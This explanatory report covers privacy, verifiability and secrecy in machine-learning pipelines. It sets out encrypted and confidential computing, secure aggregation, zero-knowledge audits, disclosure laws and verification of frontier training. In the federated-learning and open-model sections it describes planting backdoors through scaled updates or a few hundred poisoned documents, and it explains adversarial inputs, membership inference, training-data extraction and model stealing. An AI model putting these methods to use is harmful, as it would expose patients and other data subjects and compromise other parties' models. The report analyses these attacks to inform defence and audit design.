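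In May 2026, Forough and colleagues put the overhead of both methods at two to four orders of magnitude. At that rate, a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. In 2023, PUMA, a system for multi-party computation, needed about five minutes to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B, so the lower end of the range would be an improvement if models of that size can reach it. Forough and colleagues consider both methods impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters.

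The slowdown matters less for small models. If a bank's scoring model takes a thousandth of a second, even a 10,000-fold slowdown means a wait of ten seconds. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, presents HEIR, a free tool that converts trained models to work on encrypted inputs, which used to require a team of cryptographers. One of Google's demonstrations recommends content without seeing anything about the user. Kun writes that the computational overhead is falling rapidly, and Google is working with several companies that build special chips for encrypted computation.

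Homomorphic encryption does not provide integrity, as Chrapek and colleagues note. The server can run a different model on the encrypted data, and the user will decrypt a wrong answer without noticing. A user who wants both privacy and integrity also needs a proof of correct computation. Even on unencrypted data, such proofs now take about 40 to 90 times as long as the computation.

How much computation secrecy adds depends almost entirely on what the user is willing to trust. The overhead is a few per cent for a user who trusts a chip and the people who guard it, and at least a hundredfold for one who trusts only cryptography. A user who trusts neither the chip nor the host, but can publish the data, can have the computation repeated to check the result.

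### Inputs that nobody can inspect

Hiding data also makes mistakes and attacks harder to find, a drawback that speed tests do not measure. Kun gives the example of end-to-end encrypted messages, which the provider cannot check for spam or viruses. Engineers also lose some of their tools. NVIDIA switches off detailed performance measurements in confidential mode because they could leak data, so Asad and Grunseid had to find the causes of the delays in other ways.

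The problem is worst in *federated learning*. Suppose three hospitals want to train a model together but are not allowed to share patient records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the server only an update, which lists how the weights should change. The server averages the updates, sends out the new model and starts the next round.

The updates are not safe to show, because they can reveal facts about the patients. *Secure aggregation* hides them from the server with masks that cancel out. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. For a single weight, this could look as follows:

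| Hospital | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +70 − 15 | 57 |
| B | 3 | −70 + 40 | −27 |
| C | 4 | +15 − 40 | −21 |

The three numbers sent add up to 9, and so do the true updates. The server learns the total but none of the individual updates.

Mo and colleagues point out that in federated learning the server does not control what participants do on their own machines and cannot verify that they trained as promised. A single faulty update can ruin the model. If hospital C sends an update of 300 instead of 4, a server that receives the individual updates can detect and discard it. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, 305. The total may suggest an error, but the server cannot identify which hospital caused it or subtract the bad update.

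In a system that averages the updates of 1,000 phones, an attacker who controls one phone can calculate an update that plants a backdoor and multiply it by 1,000. Averaging divides it by 1,000 again, so it changes the model as much as if every phone had sent the original update. The attacker's multiplied update is enormous, but the server can read only the average, which may look ordinary.

*Validity proofs* restore some of the server's ability to check updates. Each participant adds a zero-knowledge proof that every number in its hidden update lies within an agreed range, say from −5 to 5, and that the masked numbers it sent contain that same update. Hospital C can no longer send 300. If the range is −B to B and there are n participants, one dishonest participant can move the average in each round by at most 2B/n from what an honest update would have produced.

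But hospital C can still send −5 instead of 4, which changes the total from 9 to 0. An attacker who controls many phones, or takes part in many rounds, can combine small changes that are each within the range. The proof also doesn't show where an update came from, and an update from forged patient records can have a normal size. To rule out forged records, the hospital would have to prove that it ran the agreed training program on authenticated records. For language models, such proofs take roughly a thousand times as long as the training.

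The hospitals could instead let a TEE do the averaging. The program inside it could read every update, compare them, reject the outliers and release only the total. This would require little extra computation, although the hospitals would have to trust the chip and whoever has access to it. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as an outlier. If someone later found a backdoor, and the program had deleted the updates to protect the patients, nobody could find out which hospital had planted it.

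## What publication gives away

Hiding data takes computing power and makes attacks harder to trace, so the builder of a pipeline should do it only if someone has a claim to secrecy (premise 1) or an adversary could gain something from seeing the data (premise 5).

A builder who misjudges these premises can do little about it afterwards, because taking down a published record does not remove the copies. By contrast, a company that trained on a forged record can delete it and retrain, a customer who got a wrong answer can run the query again, and the owner of a stolen signing key can revoke it. Before publishing, the builder also has to predict what people will be able to do with the record in ten years, when they will have better tools and more data to compare it with.

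### How harmless facts identify people

A zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans, although none of the three is secret. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites this result from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. A zip code has about 8,000 residents on average, and 80 years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,000 combinations. If every combination were equally common, the chance that nobody else in the zip code shared a person's combination would be about e^(−8,000/58,000), or 87%.

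Records about tastes or habits identify people in the same way. Netflix once released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) compared these ratings with the public Internet Movie Database and identified the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. An AI interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, and many of those projects end in a published paper. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication and had a language model search the web for it. The model found the right publication for six. Each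 attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some of the publications were dissertations, which identify the scientist because they have a single author.

The scientists had reasons to stay anonymous. Some had criticised colleagues, and others had admitted to doubts about their own skills or to uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Li told Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested taking the dataset down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". On that view, premise 1 held. But Li thinks the participants may have agreed to publish their words without expecting anyone to attach their names.

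A seventh interview shows why premise 5 has to cover future publications. Li's search found papers by an overlapping group of authors, but the project was apparently still under review. Once the paper appears, anyone who repeats the search will probably find it, even though the interview is unchanged.

Lermen and colleagues tried a similar attack on 33 of the scientists and believe they identified nine. They also tested it on 338 users of the forum Hacker News, after removing names and links from their profiles. The program identified 67% of them for $1 to $4 each, and 90% of its guesses were right. These users had themselves linked their accounts to their real names, so people who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to find. But a program can now do cheaply for thousands of people what a skilled investigator could always do for one.

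This matters when each record comes from a person, even if the publisher has removed the name and nothing left in the record looks sensitive. It does not affect a pipeline that reads closing prices, which do not describe anyone.

### Publishing only a hash

Publishing hashes and keeping the records private doesn't avoid these problems if the records are easy to guess. A nine-digit identity number, such as an American Social Security number, has at most 10⁹ possible values. A modern graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 digests per second, so an attacker can hash every possible number in about a second and see which digest matches. The attacker could also store all the digests in a 32-gigabyte table and use it to look up every number in a hashed database.

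The remedy is to add a secret random value r, called a *salt*, to each record x before hashing it:

c = H(r, x)

With a 128-bit salt, the attacker has to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for every possible number, which is infeasible. To prove later what the record was, the publisher reveals x and r, and anyone can recompute c. Each record needs its own salt, because a person who received a shared salt to check her own entry could use it to guess everyone else's.

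Merkle proofs can leak in the same way. A proof that Alice's blood test is in a dataset usually includes the hash of another patient's record. If that record was hashed without a salt, anyone checking the proof who knows the other patient's name and test date may need to try only a few hundred blood values to find the result.

Salts also prevent some useful checks. If a developer publishes plain hashes of its training texts, a novelist can hash a page of her book and check whether it is on the list, and an auditor can do the same with test questions. If the hashes are salted, they have to ask the developer for the salt, so the developer has to decide who may test a guess. It could well allow everyone to do so for published books, but it should allow almost no one to do so for medical records.

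### What a published model gives an attacker

An attacker who has a model's weights can search for inputs that fool it on his own computer. Suppose a picture filter multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the picture if the total is above zero. The pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a typical weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by

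10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

A change of 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels on an ordinary screen, so a person would hardly notice it. In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the input shows the attacker which way to change each pixel.

An attacker without the weights could change one pixel at a time and watch the score, which takes about 10,000 queries. The operator might notice that many queries, and many services show only the decision, not the score. The operator of a closed model can also fix a weakness when someone finds it, whereas people who keep running an old version of an open model remain exposed even if its owner releases a better one.

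The weights can also reveal who was in the training data. A model usually has a lower loss on records it was trained on than on similar new ones. In *membership inference*, the attacker checks whether the loss on a person's record is suspiciously low. If the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, correctly inferring that someone was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Open weights make this easier because the attacker can compute the loss exactly, whereas a commercial service may return only text.

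How much the attacker learns depends on what he already suspected. Suppose his test flags 40% of the people who were in the data and 1% of those who were not. In a town of 100,000 people, 500 of whom are the clinic's patients, it flags 200 patients and 995 others, so only about one in six of the people flagged is a patient. But if he already thinks there is a 50% chance that his neighbour is a patient, a flag raises that to about 98%.

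*Differential privacy* limits this kind of inference. The trainer adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e^ε. The attacker's odds therefore rise by at most the same factor. An attacker who starts out 50% sure ends up at most 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1 and at most 73% sure when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly any protection. Allen and colleagues note that the noise makes models worse and does not fully stop leaks from large ones.

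In *training-data extraction*, the attacker gets the model to repeat text from its training set, for example by giving it the beginning of a document and letting it continue. Suppose a prompt produces a certain private letter once in 100,000 attempts. A customer limited to 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of seeing it. Someone with a copy of the model isn't subject to the operator's filters or rate limits. He can run the prompt 300,000 times overnight, which gives him a 95% chance of seeing the letter.

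Membership inference and extraction matter only if the training data are secret, because nobody needs to attack a model to find out what is in a dataset that has been published in full. Publishing a model trained on private data is dangerous because the weights may reveal some of the records. Juels and Koushanfar caution that this can happen even if nobody could see the data during training.

### How long a closed model stays secret

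Openness also helps people who look for faults. Li found the problem with the interviews in only a day, although that problem was the publication itself. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of AI researchers and two organisations told a US appeals court that undisclosed training data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination. Benchmark contamination means that a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. Outsiders can look for such problems themselves if the dataset is open, but must rely on the developer if it is closed.

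A developer can't count on a closed model staying secret either, because customers learn something from every answer. Allen and colleagues cite researchers who estimated that they could steal the weights of one layer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for $8,000. A competitor can also *distil* a model by training its own model on the other's answers. OpenAI has complained that Chinese firms and others constantly try to do this. Services limit how much each customer may ask, but one person can open many accounts. Some proof systems also reveal a few weights with every proof. And if a lender's model runs on applicants' phones, Juels and Koushanfar regard it as effectively public.

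Secrecy still has some value. One layer is a small part of a model, and a distilled copy behaves somewhat differently from the original. But an attacker can search the copy for inputs that fool it, and these often fool the original too. A developer who hides a model gains time and a record of suspicious queries, but should not rely on secrecy for lasting protection.

### Attackers who must use an approved source

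Bob can try out as many bank statements as he likes on a published model, but the lender accepts only those that come from a bank through an oracle. He therefore has to find the cheapest genuine change that turns a rejection into an approval:

minimise cost(x′) subject to M(x′) = approve and x′ ∈ F

Here x′ is the new statement, M is the model and F is the set of statements the bank could actually issue to him.

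The cost of the change depends on the model. Suppose the published model relies mainly on the balance on the last day of each month, with a threshold of $5,000. Bob could borrow that sum for one night at the end of each month for six months. At 10% interest a year, this would cost him about $8, and every figure on his statements would still be authentic. If the model used the average balance over six months, he would need the money for the whole period and would pay about $250 in interest. If the model were closed, he would have to work out the rule from rejected applications.

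Requiring inputs from an approved source also makes a closed model harder to steal, as Allen and colleagues explain. Bank statements look much alike, so an attacker cannot send the strange inputs that would reveal the most about the weights. The statements also carry names, which lets the lender limit queries per person instead of per account. If a theft took a million queries and each person could make ten, the attacker would need 100,000 people. Neither restriction protects a published model, because its weights are already public.

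### What the law makes developers publish

Some governments now require developers to disclose information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if the model is open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in.

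The provider names its large public datasets and describes the others in general terms. For text and pictures collected from the web, it lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Small companies can instead list the top 5% or the top 1,000. Providers don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources, and they report the total size only as one of three very broad ranges. The European Commission says it left out these details partly to protect trade secrets. As a result, an illustrator with a small website may not find her site on the list. The Commission recommends that, if she asks, providers tell her whether they used it, but they don't have to.

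The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the law lets the EU's AI Office enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found five published summaries, none from a major provider.

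California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. The current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. Developers may give the number of data points "in general ranges". The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems made available only to federal agencies.

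Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training-data law in December 2025. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025) and that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, criticizing "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Jones Walker, he accepted that a training dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown what set its own apart from its competitors'.

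xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 18 November. By 28 November it had not published a decision, so developers still had to comply, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California maintains that xAI has not named a single secret that it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial list of sources would show rivals which data to collect. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in support of the law, which argues that large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

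The outcome matters for premise 1, because a dataset can be secret even if every page in it is public. Only the developer knows which pages it chose and how much weight it gave each, and a transparent pipeline publishes both. For a company that competes on the quality of its data, protecting these choices may be a better reason for secrecy than protecting anything in the records.

### A summary is not evidence

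Neither law creates a transparent pipeline, since a reader of a summary still has to trust the developer. OpenAI's California summary, for example, names broad groups such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. An author can use it to decide where to start asking questions, but not to check whether her book was included.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check |
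|---|---|
| A summary under EU or California law | Whether it covers the required topics |
| A Merkle root | Whether a record that comes with a proof was on the developer's list |
| A plain hash of every record | Whether a text he already has was on the list |
| The data, program and random seeds | Whether training on this data produces the published model |

In a copyright case against Meta, the company said it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*), but he had no quick way to check the list.

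Copyright can also prevent a developer from publishing data that isn't secret, which is one reason many image datasets contain only web addresses. American courts have not settled the separate question of whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. The judge in a case brought by 13 authors ruled that Meta's training was fair use, and the authors asked to appeal because other rulings had differed (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

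### Erasing a record from a permanent log

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people require a company to erase data about them in some circumstances, for example after they withdraw their consent. But a public log is useful only because nobody can erase an entry.

A developer can mostly avoid the conflict by logging a salted hash and keeping the record and its salt elsewhere. If the patient asks for erasure, the developer deletes both. The hash stays in the log, but nobody can connect it with her by testing guesses, as anyone still could with a plain hash. Proofs about other patients' records still work because they need only her hash. Lawyers and regulators would have to settle whether a leftover salted hash still counts as personal data, so a cautious developer would log one root for the whole dataset and no individual hashes.

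Erasure also makes the pipeline harder to check. A verifier who repeats the training without the patient's record will get different weights, even if the developer was honest. The developer can keep a succinct proof or an attestation from the original run, which stays valid after the record is gone. Otherwise, the developer must retrain on the remaining records and log the new root. Retraining is easy for a small scoring model but extremely expensive for a large language model.

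All of this assumes that the developer still controls the record. If it has published the dataset, strangers may have copies, and a model trained on the record may be on thousands of computers. The developer can delete its own copies and ask others to do the same, but it can't make them comply.

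## Pipelines that publish some parts and hide others

The builder of a pipeline can decide separately whether to publish the source data, the training procedure, the weights, the queries and the outputs. For example, a company that trains a diagnostic model on blood tests has to hide the patients' records and may want to keep the weights from competitors, but it can usually publish the training program without harming anyone.

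Publishing one part of a pipeline can reveal another. A developer who publishes the data, the training program and the random seeds has in effect published the weights too, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training. Published weights can leak the training data, and enough published answers let a competitor distil the model.

The table shows the main combinations. OLMo is a language model that the Allen Institute for AI publishes with its training data and code. ezkl is a tool for proving what a neural network computed, and Arc is a research system for auditing models trained on hidden data.

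| System | Source data | Training procedure | Weights | Queries and answers | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Public | Public | Public | Private if the user runs the model at home | Any training step, and whether a text was in the data |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hidden | Mostly hidden | Public | Private if the user runs the model at home | How the model behaves |
| Llama on a confidential GPU | Hidden | Mostly hidden | Public | Hidden | Which model and program the server runs |
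| ezkl | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Public for the test questions | The model's score on the test |
| ZKAudit | Hidden | Public | Hidden | Hidden, except for audit results | That the training followed the procedure, and the audit results |
| Arc | Hidden | Known to the participants | Hidden | Hidden | Nothing directly, but a customer can have his own prediction audited |
| Atlas | Hidden | Hidden, except for a record of the steps | Hidden or public | Not covered | Which steps produced the model, and in what order |

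### A secret model and a public test

When a company advertises a closed model's score on a public test, customers normally cannot check it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes a way for the company to prove the score. The company publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on every test question and makes a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. The proofs show that weights with that hash produced the answers. They keep the weights secret but reveal the model's general design.

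A customer can later demand a proof for an answer she received and compare the hashes to check that the company is serving the model it tested. The company can send the answer immediately and the proof afterwards.

The company also has to decide how much of the test to publish. If it publishes every answer, outsiders can calculate more than the advertised score and might find, for example, that a face-recognition system with high overall accuracy works much better on white men than on other people. But a competitor could use the same answers to train a copy. South and colleagues describe a further proof that reveals only the final score, which keeps the answers from competitors but also hides such weaknesses.

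In 2024 the method was practical only for small models. One proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Sable now handles a model more than 100,000 times larger, so speed is no longer the main obstacle.

A bigger problem is that the company can read a public test before it trains the model. If it puts the questions and answers into the training data, the model can memorise them and get a perfect score. The proof will still be valid, because the committed weights produced those answers.

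The company can't cheat this way if it has to publish the hash of its weights before an examiner writes the questions. A regulator could also keep a permanent secret test and publish only its hash, much as South and colleagues suggest. Someone then has to run the secret model on the secret questions, and a TEE could keep both the questions and the weights secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes safety audits that run inside a TEE, whose attestation identifies the model and the test conditions.

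### Public answers about secret data

A test score does not tell an illustrator whether the company trained on her pictures. With ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present, the company can answer her and prove the answer without publishing its data or weights:

1. The company publishes a hiding commitment to each training example.
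2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order of the examples, so the company cannot choose an order that sabotages the model.
3. The company proves every training update in zero knowledge and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
4. An outsider proposes an audit function F. The company computes F(data, weights) and proves that it used the committed data and weights.

In the illustrator's case, F would compare her picture with every training picture and report whether any is too similar. Auditing a dataset of 1,020 flower pictures this way cost $108, or about ten cents a picture. At that price, auditing LAION-400M would cost about $40 million.

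Other audits need only a sample. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues checked whether a film recommender secretly pushed an item down its rankings. Estimating the item's position to within five percentage points cost $0.42, and estimating it to within one cost $10.59. The more precise estimate cost 25 times as much because five times the precision requires 25 times as many samples.

ZKAudit has only handled image classifiers and simple recommenders. It reveals the model's architecture and doesn't detect poisoned data. The company can also refuse an audit, and sometimes it should. For example, an HIV clinic should not prove to a stranger that a particular person's record is in its training data. Someone therefore has to decide which functions outsiders may request.

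### Making sure that the audit uses the same data

ZKAudit suits a company that holds all the data itself. When several hospitals train a model by multi-party computation, an auditor investigating a bad prediction months later needs every hospital to supply its records again. A hospital that contributed bad records could quietly supply clean ones instead.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that prevents this with receipts. During training, each hospital commits to its records and signs a list of all the commitments, including those to the model and the random choices. A doctor who gets a prediction also gets a receipt that contains these commitments and covers her query and the answer. In the tests, the receipt took up 720 bytes regardless of the model's size. If she requests an audit, the hospitals and the model's owner enter their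 data again as hidden shares, and the servers check the shares against the receipt.

The obvious check is to hash the hidden data again, but hashing is very slow in multi-party computation. Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial instead. Suppose a hospital committed to the numbers 3, 1 and 4, which give

g(β) = 3β + β² + 4β³

The servers pick a random β, say 2, and compute g(2) = 6 + 4 + 32 = 42 from the hidden shares. This is fast because they only multiply shares by public numbers and add the results, which requires no messages. The hospital then proves that the polynomial it committed to also equals 42 at 2. If it had entered 5 in place of 4, the servers would have got 50, and the proof would fail.

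Two different lists of d numbers can agree for at most d values of β, and the servers choose β from a very large range. To keep the 42 secret, the hospital commits to a random mask before it learns β, and the servers reveal only the masked sum. If a check fails, the protocol identifies the party responsible.

Lycklama and colleagues estimate that training a language model with 85 million parameters in this way takes 5.4 days. Arc's checks add 11 minutes, whereas hashing would add 1.1 days. They extrapolated these figures from shorter runs and assumed that the servers follow the protocol. For a single prediction, the checks take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, but still only a few seconds for small models and a few minutes for the largest.

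The auditor can then calculate which training examples influenced the prediction most, or how much each hospital's data contributed. This could help identify a hospital that planted a backdoor, which is very hard when secure aggregation hides the updates and nobody keeps them. But a hospital that has since deleted its records can't take part, and the records stay secret only if the servers don't collude.

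### A public history of secret files

Cryptographic methods are still too slow for training large models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which nobody trusts the hardware, TEEs where people do trust it, and sampling for a constant stream of decisions.

Atlas (Spoczynski et al.) combines TEEs with a public log. A small program runs alongside each stage of the pipeline and hashes every input and output file. It records the settings, adds the hashes of the records for the input files, and signs the result with a key from the TEE. The signed record goes into the log, while the data and weights can stay encrypted.

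A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can look up the model's hash in the log and trace it back through each step. It can confirm that the maker started from a certain base model, used a dataset with a certain hash and didn't skip the safety evaluation, but it can't see whether the dataset contains forged blood tests. A regulator who later obtains the dataset can use the hash to check whether it is the one the maker used.

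In preliminary tests on two fine-tuning jobs, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. The prototype uses a TEE in the processor and does not yet cover computation on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that the log's operators are honest and exclude physical attacks on the hardware, including those in which researchers have used memory devices to steal attestation keys. Someone with a stolen key could write a false history into the log.

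### Open models and private questions

A developer can publish a model while its users keep their queries private. For example, a patient with a fast enough computer can download an open model and ask it a question at home, without any proof or attestation.

If she has to rent a server, she can use one with a TEE. Before sending her encrypted question, she checks that the hash of the weights in the attestation matches the one published by the model's developer. Because the model is open, she then knows which model it is, and others can test it for faults, whereas with a closed model she could check only that the hash is the same as last time. She can also send the server harmless questions and have someone rerun them elsewhere to check the answers, although that would not reveal whether the host copies her real questions.

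Sometimes a third party, such as an insurer, relies on the answer. Juels and Koushanfar noted in 2024 that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices in TEEs, did not give outsiders proof that Y = M(X), meaning that model M produced answer Y from question X, but could in principle do so. With such a proof, a patient could show an insurer the answer and prove which model gave it without revealing her question.

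### Removing a name from an authentic record

A person can also publish part of a single record. In Juels and Koushanfar's scheme, a patient, Alice, fetches her health record X and applies a filter f that removes her name and address. She sends the company only X′ = f(X), with a proof that X came from the hospital and that f produced X′. Without the proof, the company could not tell whether she had also changed a diagnosis.

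Besides deleting words, the filter can add noise or replace twelve months of bank statements with an average. It can also be a machine-learning model. In *πCreds* (2026), a TEE fetches the data and runs a model on them, so one attestation covers both steps and the recipient sees only the model's output.

The recipient cannot check what the filter removed. Without names, the company cannot tell whether two records belong to the same patient, so Alice could submit hers ten times and give it ten times the influence. The filter could prevent this by replacing her name with a code that is the same every time but that the company cannot trace to her. Her name might also have revealed that the hospital had attached someone else's test to her file.

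The company learns which filter Alice used, so if most patients send everything and she uses a filter that removes psychiatric diagnoses, the company may guess that she has one. Juels and Koushanfar suggest that the company accept only filters from an approved list. One standard filter for all patients would hide Alice's reasons and stop her from leaving out whatever she likes.

### Hospitals that train a shared model

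Suppose three hospitals want to train a model to recognise a rare disease. Premise 1 fails for the patients' records and the updates computed from them, so the hospitals have to hide both. Premise 5 is doubtful for the weights, because few patients have the disease and a published model may reveal who they are. Allen and colleagues list as an open question what a TEE could attest to that would give a patient meaningful assurance about this risk.

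The hospitals can satisfy premise 2 by signing their records or committing to them. Premise 3 is harder to satisfy because a hospital can sign wrong records and the other hospitals can't inspect them. Premise 4 depends on the size of the model. Arc would probably suffice for a small classifier, but a large model needs a TEE.

The hospitals can publish the training program, the shuffling seed and the rule for rejecting outliers without compromising anyone's privacy. Patients have good reason to want these published, because only the program will ever read all their records together. The best design is therefore a private pipeline that runs a published procedure. If the hospitals trained with enough differential privacy, they could publish the model too. Otherwise, they could share the weights among themselves and let other doctors send queries.

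### A fully open language model

OLMo's developers have no secrets to protect in the model, so premise 1 holds for them. It holds less well for the people whose names and writings appear in the training data. They put most of the text on public websites, but few agreed to have it collected for training.

For premise 2, users can check hashes to confirm that a downloaded copy matches the institute's dataset, but they have to trust the organisations that collected the pages that a website really served a given page years ago. Premise 3 is the weakest, because almost anyone can write on the web, and a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough for a backdoor. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the whole training run, so premise 4 holds only for sampled parts of the run that are replayed from one saved checkpoint to the next.

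Under premise 5, attackers can study OLMo's filters and weights, but defenders can search the data for backdoor triggers and leaked test questions. Researchers can also study the model's whole history. Hiding the data would not make the web more reliable or the training cheaper to repeat, so openness is the right choice for OLMo even though the premises hold only in part.

A developer that wants to keep some of its data secret could use the training records of Liu and Sharma. Outsiders would learn that the developer used undeclared data, but not what the data were.

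### An inspector at a frontier developer

Frontier developers build the most capable AI models. A government may want to know whether such a developer kept a training run below an agreed size or removed instructions for making weapons from its data. Publishing the full pipeline would let the government check, but it would also give the weights and methods to competitors and criminals, so premises 1 and 5 fail.

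*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the secret material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with company finances. The auditors would see model internals, training records and computing budgets, and interview staff. They would read the most sensitive documents on site under strict confidentiality agreements. The pipeline would then be transparent to the auditors, who could replay training steps and compare hashes without advanced cryptography.

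*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as deployable today, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

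The public would still have to trust the auditor, who could be careless or want to keep a paying client. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think companies and users will rarely find an auditor they both trust. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Within one country, where courts can punish a leak or a false report, such an auditor could replace most of the cryptography.

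Inspection is much harder between rival states, because the inspector may work for a government that wants to steal the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that both sides guard a small computing cluster together. The inspectors' program could rerun parts of the training there with access to everything, but it would report to the inspectors only whether the reruns match the developer's claims.

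In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose keeping the material secret from the inspector too. The developer would first publish a commitment to its data, starting weights and training procedure. During the run, it would publish Merkle roots of intermediate results, and a device installed by the inspector would hash the traffic between machines. The inspector could then pick a step at random, and the developer would have to prove in zero knowledge that the committed procedure produced that step's results and traffic. A running total in the proofs would show that the run stayed below, say, 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, without revealing the model's architecture.

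For each result it checks, the proof covers 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If the developer falsified 1% of the entries, the chance of missing it is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

But if the developer changed one entry in a matrix of 16.8 million, the chance of catching it would be only about 0.03%. The method is therefore a poor defence against a planted backdoor. It does suit rules about the size of a run, because nobody can hide a tenfold increase in computation by changing one number.

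Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also have not built their proposed design. They estimate that it would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model and could be ready for a first deployment in about three years. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the gradient calculation for a model with at least a million parameters. Kaizen has done this for 10 million parameters, but with whole numbers instead of the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The design also doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

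For now, states that want to check each other would have to let inspectors see some secrets or accept weaker evidence. Even an inspector who sees everything in a declared data centre would miss a second training run in an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protection to find hidden data centres. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the hidden run and how loyal those people are.
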